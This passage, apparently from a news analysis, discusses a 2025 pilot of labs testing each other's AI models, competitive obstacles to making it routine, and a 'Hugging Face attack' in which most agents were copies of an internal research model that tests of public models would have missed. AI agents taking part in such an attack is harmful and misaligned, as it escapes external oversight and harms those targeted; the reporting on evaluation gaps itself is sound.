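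The exercise was a pilot, and mutual testing does not seem to have become routine. When Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, some people thought it unlikely because competition was so fierce, Curi reported. Companies that worry about a non-profit's staff carrying secrets to a rival have even more reason to keep the rival out. The 2025 tests avoided this problem by using models already on sale. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model, which a test of public models would have missed.
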